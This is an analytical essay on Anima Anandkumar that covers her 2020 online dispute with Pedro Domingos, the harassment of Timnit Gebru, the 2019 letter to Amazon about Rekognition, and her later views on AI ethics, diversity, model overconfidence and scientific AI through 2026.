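The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science criticised Domingos, a retired professor there. Four of its leaders signed a statement saying they did not condone a "Twitter flame war belittling individuals and downplaying valid concerns over ethics in AI". They objected "in the strongest possible terms" to the word "deranged" and asked Domingos to make clear that he spoke only for himself. They also called "this whole mode of discourse" damaging, which could apply to Anandkumar as well, but did not mention her or the list. One of the four, Ed Lazowska, told GeekWire that Domingos was "within his rights to tweet". Domingos accused the school of "cowering before the Twitter mob". His former doctoral student Daniel Lowd publicly disavowed his comments.

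NeurIPS posted a vaguer notice on its homepage, saying that it would not tolerate statements and actions contrary to its code of conduct. It named no one and described no penalty, so each side could read the notice as a rebuke to the other. Clear enforcement rules, which critics of the code had wanted in 2018, would have helped.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was more even-handed. Speaking for himself, he told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI research was "absolutely essential", but that it was "hard to argue with Pedro's observations about online attacks" and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas. He was right to separate these issues. Many of the people arguing that week seem to have missed that one can support the ethics review and still think Anandkumar should not have published the list.

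Domingos published his essay in Quillette at the end of January 2021 as a guide to defeating "cancel culture". He claimed victory, saying that Anandkumar was off Twitter, that he had suffered no formal professional consequences, and that dozens of computer science professors had signed a letter to the field's professional society against "repressive actions" that limit scientific debate. He advised readers never to apologise, to mock their opponents "mercilessly" and to "goad them into overreaching", and he gave the list as an example. He also advised them never to stoop to insults, though he himself used the phrase "deranged activists".

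Domingos wrote that he had chosen this fight partly because defeating a "notorious bully" would "send a message to imitators", and that Anandkumar's corporate job made her more vulnerable than he was. He recommended using the cancellers' own tactics against them, and answered the charge of hypocrisy by saying that they punish people for their views while his side only tries to stop bullying. The distinction is sound in principle, and publishing the list was conduct, not an opinion. But Anandkumar also thought that she was opposing bullying, and so did the people who wrote to his university. When each side complains to the other's employer, the outcome depends mostly on which employer is more worried by the complaints, and Domingos, as a retired professor, had little to fear from his.

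The Next Web's columnist, writing from the other side, was similarly inconsistent. He insisted that "canceling doesn't exist", and that people whom nobody wants to work with have done it to themselves, but he was indignant that Domingos was trying to get Anandkumar fired. More usefully, he wrote that the two had argued civilly for days before the name-calling began, which counts against the idea that a mob had suddenly descended on Domingos.

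In January 2022 the Allen School repudiated another of Domingos's tweets, GeekWire reported. He had claimed that half of the women on American science and engineering faculties "were hired over more qualified men". Anandkumar had warned in her 2017 petition against the IIT quota that a quota would encourage people to think this way about women, though the American universities Domingos was describing had no such quota.

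### The harassment of Gebru

Schiffer found that Gebru was still receiving abuse at least three months after her dismissal, while Domingos was claiming victory. Anonymous accounts called her a bitch, said that Google had hired her only because she was Black, and told her to "go back to Africa". Two accounts posed as Google employees from minority groups, but the company confirmed that neither person worked there. Domingos retweeted screenshots that one of these accounts had posted, presenting them as "what people inside Google think" of Gebru. The screenshots came from Blind, an anonymous forum open to anyone with a company email address, so a real employee may have written the comments, but one employee's comments would not show what Google's staff in general thought of her.

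The most persistent critic who used his own name was Michael Lissack, who had exposed fraud in the municipal bond market in the 1990s and later pleaded guilty to harassing executives at his old firm. He read a leaked draft of Gebru's paper and attacked it as advocacy, and Domingos promoted his critique. Some of Lissack's criticisms were ordinary academic ones, such as the paper's lack of discussion of trade-offs, but he also tweeted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the controversy. He told Alex Hanna, a researcher on Gebru's team, that she was "next". After a doctoral student tweeted parts of the Quillette essay, he posted her account of her own mental illness. Twitter suspended him on 1 February 2021. When it restored his account eight days later, Domingos welcomed him back.

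Gebru argued that men like Domingos "hide behind civility and enable the trolls". Schiffer's reporting supports the claim about enabling trolls, since Domingos spread their material and defended one of the fake accounts when Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author, reported it for harassment. It does not show that he organised the abuse or wrote any of it. Gebru also blamed Dean for staying quiet while people tagged him in the posts. On 1 March he wrote that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who did not want to hear from him, and that such behaviour had "no place in scientific discourse". Gebru found the talk of cancel culture almost funny, pointing out to Schiffer that she was the one who had been fired.

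## Her wider view of ethics in AI research, 2019 to 2026

### The letter to Amazon

On 3 April 2019, Anandkumar and 25 other researchers published an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its face analysis service, to the police. The other signatories included Gebru and Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Anandkumar was a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, as The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019) noted, and biographical summaries list Rekognition among the products she worked on there.

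The letter defended *Actionable Auditing*, an audit by Inioluwa Raji and Joy Buolamwini that followed up the 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. Buolamwini (2019) cited the audit in testimony to Congress the month after the letter. It measured how often commercial programs got a person's gender wrong from a photograph of their face. Rekognition mistook women for men 19 percent of the time and darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time, according to a New York Times report that Low (2019) reposted in *Why AI Experts From Google, Facebook, Microsoft Urge Amazon To Stop Selling*. Quartz reported that Rekognition made no such errors with white men. The rate for lighter-skinned women must therefore have been well below 19 percent, so skin colour mattered as well as gender.

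Amazon had already replied to the audit in January. Its head of AI, Matt Wood, argued in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* that the auditors should have tested facial recognition, which matches one face to another, instead of facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender. He said facial analysis could not do the job of facial recognition. Amazon also said that the auditors had used an "outdated version" and that it had made significant improvements in November, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

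Wood's distinction was correct, so the 31 percent is not the chance of the police picking out the wrong woman. But the American Civil Liberties Union had separate evidence about matching. In 2018 it found that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. The signatories also made an argument that did not depend on error rates. Amazon had said it knew of no misuse by the police, and they answered that this meant little when no law required anyone to check.

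Anandkumar's own comments were narrower than the letter. In The Verge's *AI researchers tell Amazon to stop selling ‘flawed’ facial recognition*, she hoped for a "public dialogue on how we can evaluate face recognition" and said that regulation could come only after researchers had developed technical frameworks for evaluating the technology.

Several people who shared her concerns doubted that evaluation was enough. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini wrote that such services "can be abused regardless of accuracy". Software that recognises everyone equally well is also better at tracking people. In written testimony published by the House Oversight Democrats, a witness warned that weak standards could become "checkbox certification", which would let vendors call a product fair without considering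 how customers would use it. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) added that audits can harm the people they are meant to protect, partly because face data is so sensitive.

Anandkumar had signed a demand to stop sales of Rekognition, so she was not proposing that the police keep using it while researchers designed tests. Her comments don't make clear what she would have wanted if it had passed. She also did not blame the errors on who had built the software, though she made that kind of connection later.

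### Democratizing AI

In October 2020, two months before she published the block list, Anandkumar was a guest on Radical AI, a podcast run by two doctoral students. The episode was about "democratizing AI", her phrase for widening who can build, use and question the technology. According to AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2020), the hosts asked what this meant, why anyone should do it, how computer science could include more women, and what people in the industry thought of AI ethics.

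In February 2022, Anja Kaspersen interviewed her for Carnegie Council, and she described in detail what wider access to AI would take. She compared AI with nuclear physics, where secrecy about weapons had kept most interested people out. AI had free courses and plenty of public code, and she hoped that people would eventually be able to use it without programming. The main obstacle was computing power. Large companies kept the biggest models to themselves, so outside researchers could not study the models' biases or work out how to reduce them. She wanted the American government to provide computing for academics through a proposed National AI Research Resource.

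This is her most direct link between who does AI research and whether it is ethical, because people who cannot run a model cannot find its faults, whatever their gender or background. In the Rekognition audit, for example, outsiders were able to measure the errors because they had access to the product.

Openness is hard to reconcile with the position she took in 2019, though. The signatories could ask Amazon to turn away the police because Amazon controlled the service, but if anyone can download equally good software, no seller can refuse them. Anandkumar pointed out to Kaspersen that some code licences already specify ethical uses, and she wanted developers to disclose where their systems fail. Disclosure would help a careful user, but it would not stop a police force that was willing to accept the errors.

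### Why it should matter who the researchers are

Anandkumar also told Kaspersen why she thought the field needed more women and minorities. She moved quickly between unfairness to the people left out, the quality of what the field builds, and the fear of speaking up. Claims about each need different evidence, and she had more evidence for some than for others.

She approached unfairness by asking what was driving women out at each stage of their careers. In August 2022 she told Quanta Magazine that a senior woman had once lamented that women in the field were "like islands", unaware of what was going on with others or even what others were paid. As a remedy, she proposed mentors from across the field, beyond groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. She mentored students herself in a Caltech summer programme for underrepresented groups, and she praised AI4All, which works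 with high school students.

But she rarely argued from justice alone. She told Kaspersen that diversity was not a "zero-sum game" and that a healthier environment would help everyone, "including the majority". This is convincing about harassment, because ending it deprives nobody of anything they have a fair claim to. It is less convincing about jobs and university places, which are limited. The IITs created extra seats for women for that reason. If excluding women is unjust, it should end even where some men lose out, but she did not make that argument. A sceptic could accept all this and still question how much of the shortage of women comes from exclusion, which her anecdotes cannot settle.

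Her most direct link between diversity and ethics was her claim that a uniform group builds worse technology. She said AI could not be solved with "one-dimensional thinking". Her example was social media, whose design, she said, "clearly shows the lack of diversity in the people who designed it". This is weak evidence, because social media companies make money from attention, and a more varied team with the same targets might well have built the same thing. She did not compare any teams or cite a study that had.

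The face analysis audits would have been a better example. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji are Black women, and they measured an error that fell mainly on women with dark skin. That fits the idea that people are quicker to look for harms that could affect them, though it is only one case. However, Anandkumar was a senior scientist in the Amazon division that sold Rekognition, so having a woman from India in a senior position was evidently not enough. Somebody also needs the job of looking for such errors and the authority to delay a product because of them.

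She thought AI ethics needed people who understood law and historical bias, and she had seen a similar need in her own research. With Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at Caltech, she had used machine learning to study how #MeToo and the movements against it developed on Twitter. The software could pick out topics from huge numbers of tweets, but she needed someone who studied society to interpret them. This is an argument for diversity of training, which a department could increase without hiring more women.

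Kaspersen then asked whether polarised arguments online were making people too afraid to have honest discussions. Anandkumar agreed. She said that people were misunderstood "on both sides" and worried that anything they said might make them targets. Her own experience of abuse supports this, as do the students who told her they were afraid to sign her petition. She mostly blamed social media for amplifying extreme views, and said that most people she talked to in person were highly supportive. She may have been right, but the same fear may also make people hesitate to disagree with a senior professor to her face.

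She proposed talking person to person, in settings where people could safely ask questions in good faith, and not engaging with those who argued in bad faith. This was much better than the block list of 14 months earlier, but it still required someone to decide who was acting in good faith, which she had not always done carefully.

The fear she described to Kaspersen was also a fear of discussing diversity. To connect that fear with harmful AI, she would have needed cases of researchers who knew about a fault in a system and kept quiet, or who spoke up and suffered for it. Gebru's dismissal was an obvious candidate. Anandkumar came close to citing such a case when she said that people had worked hard to raise awareness of AI's risks, "sometimes even going against Big Tech", but she named nobody.

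### An oath, tests and guarantees

Much of what Anandkumar said about ethics in these interviews was about AI itself rather than who was researching it. She told Kaspersen that AI automates biased decisions that people used to make on a small scale and applies them to the whole planet, quickly and perhaps irreversibly. She asked whether anyone should want a system that works for 99 percent of people and is terrible for the other 1 percent. She found the question hard and did not answer it, but she thought companies should at least test their systems on enough data and publish the results before launch. She also thought regulators should decide what to require field by field, and be strictest in areas such as health care and transport.

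She was especially worried about overconfidence. Standard training encourages neural networks to give answers with high confidence, and they often do so even for inputs that were rare in their training data. She cited systems that had misgendered famous Black women with high confidence. In the Quanta interview she said a system should be able to report that its confidence was only 60 percent, as a person might, so that users could take the doubt into account.

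Her group had worked on methods for this. It is a sensible goal, but it would not make a system fair. If a program reported 99 percent confidence for white men and 60 percent for Black women, and was right exactly that often, its confidence would be accurate, but it would still work much worse for the women.

She had also suggested a kind of Hippocratic oath for AI researchers. She told Quanta that engineering education came out of military schools and kept some of their habits, including the belief that engineers should stick to the technical work and "let others take care of the rest". She thought this belief was wrong. She acknowledged that in a large company each person builds one part of a huge system, which makes it hard to foresee what the whole will do. An oath doesn't solve that problem, and AI researchers have no equivalent of the licensing bodies that can stop doctors from practising.

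By August 2023, when she appeared on ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, ChatGPT was in wide use and she thought the matter had become much more urgent. She talked about testing such systems for bias, toxicity and misinformation, and about a new Caltech centre on science, society and public policy that she and Alvarez were involved in. She said testing had become much harder. The Rekognition auditors could show a program a photograph and check one answer, but people can ask a chatbot anything. A tester therefore has to cover a range of likely questions, and many of the answers are not simply right or wrong.

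She wanted designers of surgical robots, drones and self-driving cars to be able to prove that their machines would do what they expected. A few successful trials, she said, should not convince anyone to use a robot in live surgery. Such proofs work best where people can define failure precisely. An engineer can specify how hard a drone may hit the ground, but it is much harder to specify what counts as an unbiased answer about politics.

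Inclusion came up only in passing. She said that remote work during the pandemic had helped people with families, long commutes or disabilities. She also missed the old Twitter, where researchers of different ages and institutions could easily find each other, and said the field needed a replacement. She was praising Twitter's technical conversations, which is compatible with her telling Kaspersen eighteen months earlier that social media was a bad place to discuss diversity.

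### Statements of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Anandkumar accepted a TIME100 AI Impact Award in Dubai. TIME reported that she called her mother, an engineer, "such a great role model right at home". The rest of her reported remarks were about science, mostly neural operators, which are AI models that learn to simulate physical processes such as weather and fluid flow. In August 2026 the magazine listed her among the "innovators" in its list of the most influential people in AI.

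Two days before that list appeared, she and the engineer Benedikt Jenik launched Accelerated Understanding, which builds AI models for physics. In AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), she contrasted the "language-centric view of intelligence", which puts humans at the centre, with her own "nature-centric view". In October she talked about designing computer chips and a catheter that cut bacterial contamination a hundredfold in Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026). In November she said at a summit in India that accuracy matters as well as speed in scientific AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI’s story in science* (2026).

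In her reported remarks on these occasions, she does not mention harassment and hardly mentions diversity beyond the tribute to her mother. She talks instead about scientific uses of AI. This does not show that she had changed her mind about the older subjects, because an award for scientific work and the launch of a physics company naturally lead to questions about physics, and she may have discussed those subjects elsewhere.

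Anandkumar told the same childhood story to Quanta in 2022 and Business Standard in 2026 to show that she likes challenges. At the new year festival of Ugadi, people eat sweet jaggery and bitter neem, and she always asked for more neem. In the Quanta interview, she also agreed with the interviewer that people in her field had to eat their neem, meaning face the truth about how it treated women.

Her concern about overconfident machines continued. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, wrote that AI trained only on data is "typically overconfident and miscalibrated" when it goes beyond its examples. Her example in 2022 had been software that misgendered Black women, and in 2026 it was an AI system that had supposedly discovered 2.2 million new material structures, many of which did not work as predicted when scientists tested them. She applied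 the same standard to her own field, writing that a few correct hurricane forecasts were not enough to prove that AI predicts extreme weather better.

In 2022 Anandkumar objected that big companies kept their large models where outsiders could not examine them. Her new company, Accelerated Understanding, is selling to businesses first, and she declined to name the chip makers it works with or the partners that supply its computing power. Many start-ups keep such things private, and a company with confidential customers can still release an open model. But if the company's models come to guide medical device design or storm warnings, outside researchers will have the same reason to want access that she gave in 2022.
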